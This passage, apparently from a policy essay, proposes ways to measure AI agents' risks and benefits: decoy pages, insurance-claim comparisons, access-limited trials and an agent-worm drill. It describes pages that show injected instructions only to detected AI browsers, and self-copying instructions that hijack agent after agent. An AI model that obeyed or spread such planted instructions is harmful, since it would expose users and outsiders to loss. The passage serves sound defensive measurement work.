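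The decoys would have to look like real agents. Barr warns that attackers can recognize an AI browser with a few lines of code, so a malicious page could show its instructions only to agents and look harmless to everyone else. Researchers could open each page twice, once as an ordinary browser and once as an AI browser, and compare the results.

Decoys mostly attract attackers who try many targets. A spy who wants one company's files will write to that company, so researchers could learn little from a low count about the risk to banks or government offices. They would also have to repeat the count every few months, because attackers' habits will change. Security researchers already use decoys to study other attacks, including those on the PHP2Shell flaws, but nobody has published a regular count of this kind for agents.

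### Insurance claims

Insurers could compare claims from firms that use agents with claims from similar firms that don't. Suppose each group has 10,000 firms, and in one year the firms without agents make 200 claims and the firms with agents make 260. The difference is probably too large to be chance. If the average claim is $500,000, agents add an average of $3,000 a year to each firm's losses. An agent that saves a firm $7,000 a year before these losses, as in the first example of a deployer's gains, would still be worth having unless it also cost outsiders more than $4,000 a year.

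The comparison would be fairer if insurers followed the same firms before and after they adopted agents, because firms that adopt early may be more careless, or better run, than the rest. Insurers would also need to know which systems each firm's agents can access.

Insurance claims leave out most harm to strangers, and if insurers start to exclude agents from their policies, claims may fall while the harm grows. Verizon's insurance records could supply some of the data, but neither Verizon nor any insurer has published claims broken down by how agents were used. Insurers may prefer to keep such figures private, since good data on a new risk helps them set better prices than their competitors.

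### Measuring finished work and the value of access

A trial of agents' benefits should count work that somebody uses, as Demirer and colleagues tried to do with software releases. Researchers should randomize whole teams instead of individuals and follow them for a year, so that colleagues' checking and later repairs count against the time saved. If teams with agents deliver 20% more finished work at the same quality, there is a strong case for using agents for that kind of work. If checking and repairs cancel the gain, even a small risk would be hard to justify.

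In METR's second trial, many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Researchers can avoid that problem by giving everyone the same agent and varying only what it can access. One group's agent would have access to email, files and payments, and another's would have access to only what each task needs.

This trial would also measure how much usefulness people lose when they limit an agent's access, which is the question on which Whittaker and her opponents differ most. Suppose the agent with broad access saves ten minutes a week and the limited one saves eight. At $30 an hour, the extra two minutes are worth $52 a year. The researchers could send both groups harmless test attacks, much as companies send their staff fake phishing emails, and record what a real attacker would have gained. If broad access added more than $52 a year in expected losses to users and outsiders,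 the limited agent would be the better product. If the limited agent saved only one minute a week, the extra time from broad access would be worth $234 a year, and the critics would have to show added losses above that amount.

None of these trials can measure the chance of a disaster that happens once in decades. The best available substitute is a drill. The agencies recommend test attacks on groups of agents that work together, and "chaos testing", in which engineers deliberately break part of a system to see whether the rest keeps working. Agent makers could release a harmless self-copying instruction among thousands of test agents with realistic contacts and permissions, then count how many further agents each hijacked one reaches. An outbreak grows when that average is above one, so such a result would justify stricter limits before anyone had suffered a loss, while an average well below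 one would be good news for the defenders. Guan and colleagues' worm experiment shows that researchers can run such a drill safely, but it included no ordinary users' agents.
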